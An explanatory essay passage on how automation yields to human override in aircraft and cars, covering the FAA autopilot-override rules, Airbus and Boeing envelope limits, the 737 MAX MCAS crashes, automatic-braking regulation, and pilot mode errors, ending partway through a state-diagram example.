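The Nagoya crash prompted the FAA to set up a Human Factors Team, which reported in June 1996. According to *Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), a proposal from the European Aviation Safety Agency, the team found that the problem occurred across aircraft types, manufacturers, operators and regions. Pilots misunderstood what their automation could do and differed over whether to switch it off when something unusual happened. The team recommended updating the rules for flight guidance systems, which cover autopilots, automatic thrust and the steering cues shown to pilots.

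In August 1997 the FAA gave the job to a *harmonisation working group* of regulators and industry experts, who were meant to produce a common text for Europe and North America within 18 months. The group sent its recommendations to the FAA on 26 April 2002, eight years after the crash. Its report, in the FAA's *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System*, explains why the group did not simply forbid pilots to override an engaged autopilot: if the normal way of disconnecting it fails, pushing harder on the controls may be the crew's last resort. The group therefore recommended making overrides safe through the system's design.

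The FAA adopted the new rule in April 2006. Paragraph (l) of 14 CFR 25.1329, *Flight guidance system*, forbids the autopilot from creating "a potential hazard" when the crew applies an override force. Paragraph (m) extends the same protection to the thrust levers, which would have covered the Tahiti landing. Paragraph (i), discussed in a later section, covers showing the crew which mode is active. The working group had written "unsafe condition" in paragraph (l), and EASA kept those words in its proposal. The American wording reads as slightly stricter, though the two regulators intended their rules to have the same effect.

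According to the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), the rule applies only to new designs and some design changes, so aircraft already in service kept their old autopilots unless a separate directive covered them. The FAA estimated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years, but acknowledged that it was not certain the changes would have prevented earlier accidents. The working group called its own list of eleven relevant accidents and incidents a "very subjective assessment".

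### What counts as compliance

Paragraph (l) states a result and leaves the method open. The FAA's advisory circular 25.1329-1C describes two acceptable methods, although manufacturers may propose others.

In one, the autopilot disengages when the crew applies a "significant" force, meaning a force consistent with an intention to overpower it. Bumping the column while climbing into the seat should not disconnect it. Under normal conditions, the disengagement must not disturb the flight path more than slightly. Another provision of the circular directly addresses the Moscow upset. If a pilot pushes for a long time without reaching the threshold, the automatic trim should not run so far against the pilot that the aircraft would lurch when the autopilot disengages.

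In the other method, the autopilot stays engaged however much force the pilot applies. The manufacturer must then show that a sustained override creates no hazard, even if the pilot suddenly releases the controls. The circular lets the manufacturer reduce the hazard with a suitable alert and a crew procedure. The A300 already had a procedure, and it failed at Nagoya, so the alert matters a good deal.

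The circular's "bark before bite" section calls for an alert before the autopilot hands over an aircraft that would be hard to fly by hand. Under this guidance, the autopilot should preferably stay engaged in a badly trimmed aircraft until the crew are ready. This is an exception to the idea that automation should give way at once.

### Yielding to any force

Two other accidents show the problem with an autopilot that disconnects at a touch, which is the obvious remedy if the trouble at Nagoya was that the autopilot did not disconnect.

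On 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, was circling near Miami while its crew worked on a faulty landing-gear light. The autopilot was holding it at 2,000 feet. US investigators concluded that the captain had probably leaned on the control column as he turned to speak to the flight engineer. A light push was enough to release the altitude hold, but the autopilot stayed engaged in a mode that kept whatever pitch the pilot had last set. The aircraft descended so gently that nobody noticed in time to prevent a crash, which killed 101 people.

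A small mismatch between the two autopilot computers added to the danger: one released the altitude hold at about 15 pounds of force and the other at about 20. A push between 15 and 20 pounds could turn off the altitude-hold light on the captain's side and leave the first officer's lit. A chime sounded when the aircraft had lost 250 feet, but the crew did not react.

In March 1994, a month before Nagoya, a pilot of Aeroflot flight 593 let his teenage son sit at the controls of an Airbus A310 over Siberia. The boy turned the wheel against the autopilot for about half a minute. The autopilot then disengaged from the ailerons, which bank the aircraft, but kept operating the other controls. A light came on but no alarm sounded, and the crew, who were used to the audible warnings in Soviet-built aircraft, missed the light. The aircraft rolled into a steep bank and eventually crashed, killing all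 75 people aboard.

In both cases the automation gave up part of its control to a person who had not meant to take it, and because it gave up only part, the aircraft still felt as if it were flying itself. The current rule would address part of this problem. An autopilot that disengages must now give each pilot a visual and an audible warning, and the FAA's circular calls for a separate indication for each axis if the crew can engage the axes separately. But losing an altitude hold is a mode change, and the circular reserves sounds for special cases of those.

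### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold lets a frightened pilot take over easily, and also lets a knee or an elbow do it. A high one prevents accidental releases but lengthens the struggle when the pilot means it. These are the two errors from the start of the report, and the forces in use vary accordingly:

| Control | Force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| L-1011 column, 1972 | About 15 or 20 pounds (7 or 9 kg) | Releases altitude hold only |
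| Example in the FAA's circular, outside the approach | 25 pounds (11 kg) | Disconnects the autopilot |
| A300-600 column, most modes | 33 pounds (15 kg) | Disconnects the autopilot |
| A300-600 column, land and go-around modes before the bulletin | No force is enough | Moves the elevator while the autopilot trims against it |

The balance changes with the phase of flight. An unwanted disconnection at cruising altitude usually leaves time to re-engage the autopilot, but one just before an automatic landing in fog may not. The FAA has therefore accepted higher disconnect forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds. But a real conflict between pilot and autopilot is also most dangerous near the ground, as the Nagoya crash showed.

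A designer can also consider how long the push lasts, because a bump is short and a deliberate push usually isn't. But waiting is risky, since the stabiliser at Nagoya needed only 18 seconds to reach its limit. I think the circular's other remedy, never letting the trim run against the pilot, is better than any fine adjustment of the threshold. With that remedy in place, a threshold that is somewhat too high demands more effort and some time from the pilot, but it doesn't make the aircraft impossible to hold level.

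### Adding the inputs together

The same problem arises between two people. On Airbus aircraft from the A320 onwards, each pilot has a sidestick with no mechanical link to the other. If both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the two inputs, up to the maximum for a single stick. If one pilot pulls back 10 degrees and the other pushes forward 6, the aircraft responds as if one pilot had pulled back 4, which neither wanted. If both pull back 5 degrees to make the same correction, they get twice what each intended.

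Neither pilot can feel the other's input through an Airbus sidestick. The cockpit has warning lights, a spoken "dual input" warning, and a button that gives sole control to the pilot holding it down. In the loss of AirAsia flight 8501 in December 2014, the first officer held his stick almost fully back during the stall while the captain at times pushed forward, and the sum of their inputs kept the nose up. The crew of Air France 447, discussed under takeovers, also had uncoupled sticks.

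Linked columns, as on most Boeing aircraft, let each pilot feel what the other is doing, but they do not prevent the pilots from pulling against each other. On an Air France Boeing 777 approaching Paris in April 2022, the pilots did so hard enough to separate the two columns briefly, though they landed safely. The link is built to give way so that one pilot can still fly if the other column jams.

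In cars with lane-keeping assistance, the driver's hands and the assistance motor also turn the same steering system, so their inputs add together. UN Regulation 79, which many countries apply, caps the force a driver needs to override such a system at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. A lower threshold makes evasive steering easier, but many cars also use light pressure on the wheel as evidence that the driver is paying attention, so the software has to distinguish a resting hand from an attempt to steer. UN Regulation 157, for cars that can drive themselves in their lane, requires a threshold that combines force with duration.

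Here too, there is a risk that the automation will switch off only partly. In many versions of Tesla's software, turning the wheel firmly cancels the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control on. A driver who grabs the wheel to avoid an obstacle may assume that the whole system has switched off, while the car keeps holding its speed.

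## Limits the operator cannot exceed

A *hard limit* is a built-in limit that the operator cannot exceed. A *soft limit* resists or warns the operator but gives way to deliberate effort. Airbus and Boeing made different choices between the two for their *fly-by-wire* airliners, in which the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers that move the surfaces on the wings and tail. The computers can therefore reduce a command before it takes effect, even when the pilot is flying by hand.

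### Airbus and Boeing

The limits concern three quantities in particular. *Bank* is how far the aircraft tilts sideways. *Load* is lift divided by the aircraft's weight, measured in g. *Angle of attack* is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Raising it increases lift up to a critical angle, beyond which the wing stalls and lift falls.

| The pilot commands | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
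|---|---|---|
| Too much bank | The aircraft banks to 67 degrees and no further, and returns to 33 when the pilot releases the stick | Beyond about 35 degrees the wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold the bank with extra force |
| Too much load | The computers stop at 2.5 g, or 2 g with the wing's slats extended | The column gets heavier, but the pilot can pull past 2.5 g |
| Too high an angle of attack | The computers hold the angle short of the stall and normally add full thrust | The column gets heavier and shakes, but the pilot can pull on into a stall |

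Airbus says in *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023) that flight envelope protection is meant to provide the best performance and control authority with the least risk of losing control or damaging the aircraft. Boeing told FlightGlobal that 777 pilots are "the final authority for flying the airplane". The 777 has a guarded switch that gives the pilot direct control. Airbus pilots have no equivalent single switch, although their aircraft drop some or all of the limits after certain failures.

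### The argument for hard limits

Airbus argues that computers can determine the limit more accurately than the pilot can, that the pilot gains nothing by exceeding it, and that a pilot in a hurry can pull the stick fully back without fear of doing so. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (1999) set out the dispute through the views of John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, and Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot from the Air Line Pilots Association.

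Lauber had a good reason to trust the computers to identify the limit. Few pilots experience close to 2.5 g in training, and an airline pilot may rarely exceed 1.25 g in a whole career. But the computers depend on their sensors. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false spikes in the angle-of-attack data. The computers twice pitched the nose down to prevent a stall, although none was imminent, and more than 100 people were hurt. In November 2014, two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in position, and the computers rejected the third, which was working. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back. European regulators then gave crews a procedure for removing the limit by switching off two of the three air data units.

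Software can also wrongly block a pilot's command when the sensors are working. In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed fast on a wet runway at Warsaw, and the pilot selected reverse thrust. The software blocked both reverse thrust and the panels that reduce the wing's lift until it registered a landing. It registered the landing too late because the wings were still producing lift and the wheels were skimming over the water. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. According to FlightGlobal, the accident report concluded that the accident would probably not have happened without the delay.

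Whether a pilot gains anything beyond the limit depends on which limit it is. Pulling past the stalling angle reduces lift, so there is almost never a reason to do it. Load is different, because the structure has a 50% safety margin above 2.5 g and should withstand about 3.75 g. Pulling harder lets a fast aircraft climb out of a dive more tightly:

*Radius of the pull-up = speed² ÷ (9.8 × (load − 1))*

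At 150 metres a second, roughly 290 knots, an aircraft pulling up follows an arc with a radius of about 1,530 metres at 2.5 g and 920 metres at 3.5 g. Rogers therefore proposed a sidestick button that would allow an extra half g at the first press and another half at the second. He argued that overstressing an aircraft was better than hitting a mountain. Lauber replied that the extra half g could stall an aircraft already on the edge of a stall, and that no data existed on which to base training.

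Rogers's button would help less often than his argument suggests. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so an aircraft flying at 1.3 times its stalling speed, as on a typical approach, stalls at about 1.7 g. The 2.5 g limit matters only above about 1.6 times the stalling speed. A pilot who sees a hill ahead on a slow approach needs the best angle of attack, and raising the load limit would not help.

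When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, it is valuable for the pilot to be able to pull up without fear of stalling. If an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers find the best angle, retract the speed brakes and add takeoff thrust. The Boeing 757, an older design, lacks these functions. In 1995, the crew of an American Airlines 757 pulled up before a mountain near Cali, Colombia, but left the speed brakes out. The aircraft hit the mountain near its summit, killing 159 people. Investigators thought it might have cleared the ridge if the speed brakes had been retracted.

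The objection is that pilots can remain fearless after the protection is gone. FlightGlobal compares the effect of the A320's early publicity to the claim that the Titanic was unsinkable. The aircraft had its first fatal accident after three months in service and another in 1990. Investigators found no fault with the equipment in either case, but the pilots had not fully understood what it would and would not do. If a failure has removed the stall limit, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back can stall the aircraft, as the crew of Air France 447 did.

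### China Airlines 006 and US Airways 1549

Supporters of soft limits cite China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP that lost power in its outermost right engine over the Pacific in February 1985. The autopilot held altitude while the speed fell and the uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to one side. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, which tore off parts of the tail, but they were able to land at San Francisco. Under a 2.5 g limit, the aircraft would have pulled out of the dive in a wider arc and lost more height.

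Lauber answered that an Airbus would have given up altitude to keep its speed, so the upset would not have developed. That is plausible for this chain of events, but it doesn't address an aircraft that ends up in a dive for another reason, such as severe turbulence behind a larger aircraft. The flight also doesn't show that 5 g was necessary, since the crew had 9,000 feet left. The pull that saved them could also have torn off the rest of the tail.

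US Airways flight 1549, an A320, lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese in January 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. The NTSB found that the software's limits had let the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, pull fully back just above the water without risking a stall, as Airbus had claimed they would. It also found that a feature that damps slow pitching oscillations had weakened his nose-up commands in the last seconds. As a result, the wing produced less lift than he had asked for. It never reached the maximum angle that the limits allow, and the aircraft hit the water while descending at about 12.5 feet a second, against the 3.5 that Airbus had assumed for a ditching. Sullenberger later argued that he could have touched down more gently without that feature.

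### When blocking costs less

A simple rule can make the disagreement more precise. Let *q* be the share of limit-exceeding commands that are justified, *J* the cost of blocking a justified one, and *U* the cost of allowing an unjustified one. For an average command, a hard limit costs *qJ* and no limit costs *(1 − q)U*. A designer should therefore block the command if:

*qJ < (1 − q)U*

Suppose that blocking a justified command costs 40 times as much as allowing an unjustified one, so that *J* = 40*U*. With *U* as the unit of cost, the results are:

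| Share justified (*q*) | Cost of blocking | Cost of allowing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 0.99 | Block |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.98 | Block |
| 3% | 1.20 | 0.97 | Allow |

The answer changes when *q* is 1 in 41, or about 2.4%. Nobody knows *q* that accurately for airliners, because pilots rarely try to exceed the limits. But under this rule, one aircraft might sensibly have a hard limit on angle of attack, where *q* is close to zero, and a soft limit on load. The same reasoning applies to actions that an AI agent may not take even with a reviewer's approval.

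The rule compares blocking with free permission, so it leaves out the soft limit. Suppose a heavy control column deters 80% of unjustified commands and 10% of justified ones. If 2% of commands are justified (*q* = 2%), the soft limit's expected harm is 0.08 from justified commands that pilots abandon and 0.20 from unjustified ones that get through. The total of 0.28 is well below the 0.80 for blocking. With these invented figures, a hard limit does less harm only if fewer than about 1 command in 180 is justified. The comparison depends on whether pilots under stress notice and understand the resistance, which designers can measure in a simulator.

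### The autopilot nobody aboard could switch off

In 2006 Boeing received a patent for an autopilot meant to defeat hijackers. The pilots, sensors on the aircraft, or a government agency using a radio or satellite link could activate it. It would then fly the aircraft to a chosen airfield and land it, and nobody on board could take back control.

The people trying to switch off an anti-hijacking autopilot are almost always the hijackers during a real hijacking and almost always the crew after a false activation. Airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, so one false activation per million flights would lock over 30 crews out of the controls annually, probably more than the number of hijackings the system could stop. Some of those crews might also have a fire or a sick passenger to deal with. An attacker who broke into the radio link could also hijack the plane from the ground.

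The strongest case for the system is Germanwings flight 9525. In March 2015, its co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. The descent lasted about ten minutes, so someone on the ground would have had to recognise what was happening and activate the system within that time. There is no public evidence that any airliner has carried such a system, and concern about hacking has been one obstacle to its adoption.

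### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing regards the pilot as the final authority, but on the 737 MAX it installed software that repeatedly moved the stabiliser against the pilots' commands. Two aircraft crashed as a result, killing 346 people.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engines produce extra lift that helps raise the nose, so the column would have become lighter to pull as the aircraft neared a stall. US rules require the pull to keep getting heavier. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which trimmed the nose down so that the pilot had to pull harder. Its purpose was similar to that of a soft limit, but a heavy column stops resisting when the pilot lets go, whereas MCAS left the stabiliser in its new position.

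MCAS worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off, in this sequence:

1. It read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the reading was too high, it moved the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees towards nose down, over about ten seconds.
3. The pilot could interrupt and reverse this movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, it started again if the reading was still high.

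Pulling the column back cut off the electric trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS, which Boeing had designed to operate while a pilot was pulling back near a stall. To stop MCAS completely, the crew had to use two cutout switches on the centre console. These also disabled the pilots' own electric trim and left them to trim with a hand wheel.

Pilots were not told about any of this. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move crews from the older 737 without simulator training, and it persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manuals. The FAA officials responsible for training believed MCAS operated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, but Boeing had extended it to low speeds and raised the maximum movement it could command from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. A jury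 acquitted one of them the following year.

Boeing assumed that a crew would recognise a false activation as a runaway stabiliser, for which pilots memorise a drill. Certification guidance allowed Boeing to assume that the crew would respond within four seconds. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012. The NTSB also found that Boeing's tests had reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off.

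Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. The captain's column shook with a false stall warning for nearly the whole flight, and the crew had conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The captain reversed MCAS more than 20 times with the electric trim. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, but used the cutout switches and completed their flight with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

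Boeing and the FAA then told airlines to use the runaway stabiliser drill. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim and flying very fast, with the engines still at high thrust. The force of the air made the hand wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

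Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the crews. Indonesia's report on Lion Air criticised Boeing's assumptions, the reliance on one sensor and the missing documentation, but also the airline's maintenance and the crew's performance. After Ethiopia's final report in 2022, the American and French investigators accepted that MCAS was central but objected that the report said too little about what the pilots did. Their objection has some merit, because the engines' thrust made the hand wheel harder to turn, but it does not excuse Boeing's design. The pilots had the authority to override MCAS and, for most of each flight, the means. But Boeing had overestimated their ability to work out what was happening, and the crew who succeeded had an extra person to help them.

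The redesign mostly reduced what MCAS could do. The new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. The FAA (2020) required this software before the aircraft could fly again, along with new display software, revised crew procedures, rerouted trim wiring, a test of the angle-of-attack sensors and a check flight. It also required simulator training. Limiting MCAS is a better safeguard than training crews to respond faster, because a crew that misdiagnoses the fault can still keep the nose up.

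That left the false stall warning, which had distracted both crews while they tried to diagnose the trim. When European regulators cleared the MAX in January 2021, they allowed crews to stop the control column from shaking when the stall warning was false. The US Congress later required a permanent solution. Starting one year after the FAA approves the 737-10, a longer version of the MAX, newly built MAX aircraft must have a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings (FAA, 2025). They must also have a *synthetic* angle of attack, which software estimates from other data. According to another FAA notice, the agency had not yet approved the 737-10 at that point, so the one-year period had not begun.

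Letting crews silence warnings creates a new risk that a confused crew could silence a real warning. The synthetic estimate should reduce that risk by giving the crew another reading to check against, as long as whatever broke the sensor has not also corrupted the data behind the estimate.

### Speed assistance and automatic braking in cars

The European Union chose a soft limit for car speed. Since July 2024, it has required every new car sold there to have *intelligent speed assistance*, which reads the speed limit from road signs, a map or both. When the driver exceeds the limit, the car may sound a warning, vibrate, push back through the accelerator pedal or reduce its own speed. The driver can override all of these by pressing the accelerator, and can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

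The decision rule supports this choice because the system often misjudges the limit. EU test rules require it to be right over 90% of the test distance, so a system that passes can still make mistakes, and a hard limit could then hold a car to a town speed on a motorway. Critics of this choice can reply, correctly, that most speeding is not justified, but in many of the cases where it is, the system would have misjudged the limit.

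The United States has been stricter about automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked enough. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (FMVSS 127, eCFR) forbids manufacturers to provide a control that puts the system in a mode where it no longer meets the standard. Exceptions cover police vehicles, towing, low-range four-wheel drive, and cases where another vehicle system would interfere with the braking. The system must return to its normal mode every time the driver starts the car, with a narrow exception for off-road driving.

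This is a hard limit on switching the system off, which matters more than a limit on a single override. A driver who cancels one unwanted stop is protected again a moment later, but one who turns the system off may forget that it is off, like the truck drivers in Schmidt and Herrmann's example. UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe, instead permits an off control but requires at least two deliberate actions to use it. It also requires the system to come back on at the next start, in case the driver forgets.

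Carmakers asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to permit a manual off control too. The agency refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), saying the rule already met their concerns. Toyota had warned that a system with a misaligned sensor could brake for no reason if it could not be deactivated. NHTSA agreed that a system that detects a malfunction may reduce its own functions, as long as it alerts the driver. This does not help when the system is wrong and does not detect it. The standard includes two tests for false braking, one of which uses a steel plate lying in the road, but they cannot cover everything a car will meet.

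False braking does happen. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a report for truck drivers, describes 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a travel lane with nothing in front of them. FMVSS 127 doesn't apply to trucks this heavy, and 18 complaints are weak evidence of how often cars do the same. NHTSA expects the standard's benefits to be much larger, with at least 360 lives saved and 24,000 injuries avoided each year.

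The industry mainly objects to the standard's requirement that cars avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h in every test run. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, calls this practically impossible with available technology and sued on 17 January 2025. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court paused the case six weeks later at the request of the new administration's transport department. The case was still pending in November 2026, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report.

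On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests of 2025 models in which systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts a final rule, although some trade publications described the extension as already decided. Besides the delay, FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* lists clearer tolerances for test speeds and a procedure for checking that systems detect their own malfunctions, neither of which would give drivers an off switch.

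## Modes and mode errors

A *mode* is a system setting that determines what effect an input has. The A key, for example, types a small letter when Caps Lock is off and a capital when it is on. Someone who types a password without noticing that Caps Lock is on makes a *mode error*, an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the textbook *Behind Human Error*, calls this a breakdown of person and machine together. The error requires both a user who loses track of the mode and a system that responds differently to the same input depending on the mode.

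A careful typist can remember how Caps Lock is set because it changes only when somebody presses the key, but many automated systems also change mode by themselves. According to *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993), an airliner's automation may do so because it has reached a target, such as a chosen altitude, or because the pilot's instructions would lead to an unsafe speed. Over Moscow in 1991, the autopilot changed mode by itself, which altered what a push on the column did. A pilot who remembers every button press can still miss such a change, and has to see it on a display or predict it.

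A pilot can also select a mode by accident. In February 1990, an Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, killing 92 people. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier. Selecting a new altitude within that range also activated open descent, a mode that reduced the engines to idle and did not apply the altitude limits programmed for the approach. The crew realised what had happened about ten seconds before impact.

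Operators can know which mode is active and still misunderstand what the automation will do. The captain at Nagoya knew that go-around mode was active, but the crew did not understand that pushing the column would leave the autopilot engaged in that mode. Sarter and Woods therefore define *mode awareness* as the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. They also point out that older devices did nothing until the user acted, so a mode error had to be an action. When automation flies the aircraft for hours, a mode error can also be a failure to act.

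### What airline pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 45% agreed that they still did not understand some modes and features of the *flight management system*, the computer that can fly a programmed route. Pilots also described specific surprises, and 28 of their reports concerned mode changes they had not commanded. These happened most often when the autopilot stopped holding the selected rate of climb or descent because the aircraft's speed had left its target range.

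Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the 45% may be too high. But pilots could report only the gaps they knew about. To find the others, Sarter and Woods had 20 volunteers each fly an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in service, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did.

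Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse when the task depended on knowing what a mode would do next:

| Task | What the pilot needed to know | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots | Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it | 16 left out disconnecting it |
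| Predict the two main thrust indications during takeoff | Which modes the autothrottle passes through | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
| Say when go-around mode becomes available on landing | It does so below 2,000 feet | 5 knew the height, and 8 more knew only that it depended on height |
| Leave the automatic approach mode to avoid other traffic | Three methods work | 7 knew none, and 7 mixed a method that works with one that does not |

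During the final descent, the observer also cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. This removed some symbols from the display, but a warning flag appeared only on the standby instrument. Some pilots took several minutes to notice the failure, although they were looking straight at the display.

Experience helped with some tasks. All six trainees failed to predict what the autopilot would do if they demanded too steep a climb, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots. But experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The pilots had never noticed these gaps because ordinary flights seldom exposed them.

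The results are better evidence of gaps in pilots' knowledge than of accident risk. They cannot show how often such errors occur in service, because the participants were twenty volunteers from one airline. Several tasks also asked pilots to describe an action without performing it, and a pilot who forgets the autothrottle in a description might still notice the throttles moving.

A later and larger study suggests that the gaps depend a good deal on the particular mode. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share who gave complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% to 86% across the events. Pilots' carelessness alone would not easily explain this variation. Sarter and Woods (2000) drew a similar conclusion from full simulated flights in *Team play with a powerful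 and independent agent*, writing that a lack of mode awareness is "not simply a pilot problem".

### Air Inter 148: two meanings of 33

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. Its autopilot had two descent modes. In one, the pilot chose the angle of the flight path, and in the other the vertical speed. The pilot set both with the same knob, and both appeared in the same small window. A setting of "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, while "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute.

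An aircraft flying a 3.3-degree path at 150 knots descends about 880 feet a minute. The aircraft was descending at about 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast. French investigators thought it most likely that the crew had tried to set the angle while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, but they could not rule out other explanations, including a fault in the control panel. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system, which might have alerted the crew in time.

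A decimal point and a label on the panel distinguished the modes, and the main flight display gave further clues, but a busy crew could easily read the number they expected. Sarter and Woods noticed that people say the two settings quite differently, "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two point five degrees", but the window made them look almost the same. Airbus later changed the window to show vertical speed with four digits, so a descent of 3,300 feet a minute now appears as "-3300". Pilots can recognise the mode from the number itself.

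### Asiana 214: an autothrottle that did not hold speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The captain flying was new to the 777, and an instructor was supervising him.

The aircraft was too high on the approach, so the captain selected *flight level change* mode to descend faster. But the crew had already set an altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the autopilot began to climb towards it. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the throttles back to idle. This put the autothrottle into hold mode, in which it stayed on but left the throttles wherever the pilot put them and no longer controlled the speed.

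None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, although the main display showed "HOLD". The speed fell from the target of 137 knots to about 103, and the crew tried to go around too late. The captain told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to add power. Leaving the throttles alone would have been reasonable if the autothrottle had been in speed mode.

Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but it also blamed the design. It argued that the automation had disabled its own speed protection without adequate warning, and that the low-speed alert came too late for the crew to recover. Boeing replied that the aircraft and its systems had worked as designed, and that the crew should have abandoned an approach that was plainly unstable. Hold mode exists so that a pilot can set the thrust by hand without the autothrottle counteracting the input.

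The NTSB largely agreed with Boeing about the cause and with Asiana about the design. Its 2014 report gave the probable cause as the crew mismanaging the descent, monitoring the speed poorly, unintentionally switching off automatic speed control, and deciding late to go around. One contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

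Boeing had received a warning about this design. During trials of the 787, which has similar logic, an FAA test pilot had been surprised that the autothrottle did not respond to falling speed in hold mode. European regulators had also recommended an improvement, and Boeing had added an explanation to the 787's manual. This history suggests that the captain's misunderstanding was not peculiar to him.

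The NTSB made nonbinding recommendations to the FAA, Boeing and Asiana. It asked the FAA to review how the 777's automation controls speed and to use the results to help manufacturers make their designs more intuitive. It asked Boeing to clarify the 777's manual and to develop and evaluate a change that would keep its wide-body aircraft from getting too slow. It asked Asiana for more manual flying and better training on the automation.

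The FAA also advises pilots to check the mode display whenever they make a change on the autopilot's control panel, according to Avi-Go, an aviation website. The advice is sensible, but following it might not have revealed this mode change, because the captain triggered hold mode by moving the throttles.

### Comparing the machine with the operator's picture of it

Designers can look for some of these traps before anyone flies the aircraft. Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel and Asaf Degani of NASA developed a formal test of whether a display and a manual give operators enough information. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, represent both the machine and the operator's picture of it as *state diagrams*, in which each circle is a condition and each arrow is an event that leads from one condition to another. The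 test has four steps:

1. Draw the machine, including changes it makes by itself.
2. Draw the operator's picture, using only what the display and manual provide.
3. Run the two diagrams together from the start. An event that the operator can observe moves both, while a hidden event moves only the machine.
4. Examine every pair of conditions the two diagrams can reach together.

In an *error state*, the operator's picture shows a different mode from the one the machine is in. In a *blocking state*, the machine can make a change that the display shows but the operator's picture omits, such as an automatic shift missing from the manual. If the test finds neither, the display and manual are correct for the task.

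Heymann and Degani use a vehicle with low, medium and high gears. The driver changes gear with a lever, but low gear also has three internal levels, and the vehicle moves between them automatically. Pushing the lever up from level 1 or 2 selects medium, while pushing it up from level 3 skips medium and selects high. The display shows the gear but not the level. Suppose that the driver has learned that one push up from low gives medium:

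| Event | Machine | Driver's picture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Low, level 1 | Low | They agree |
| Automatic shift | Low, level 2 | Low | They agree |
| Automatic shift | Low, level 3 | Low | They agree |
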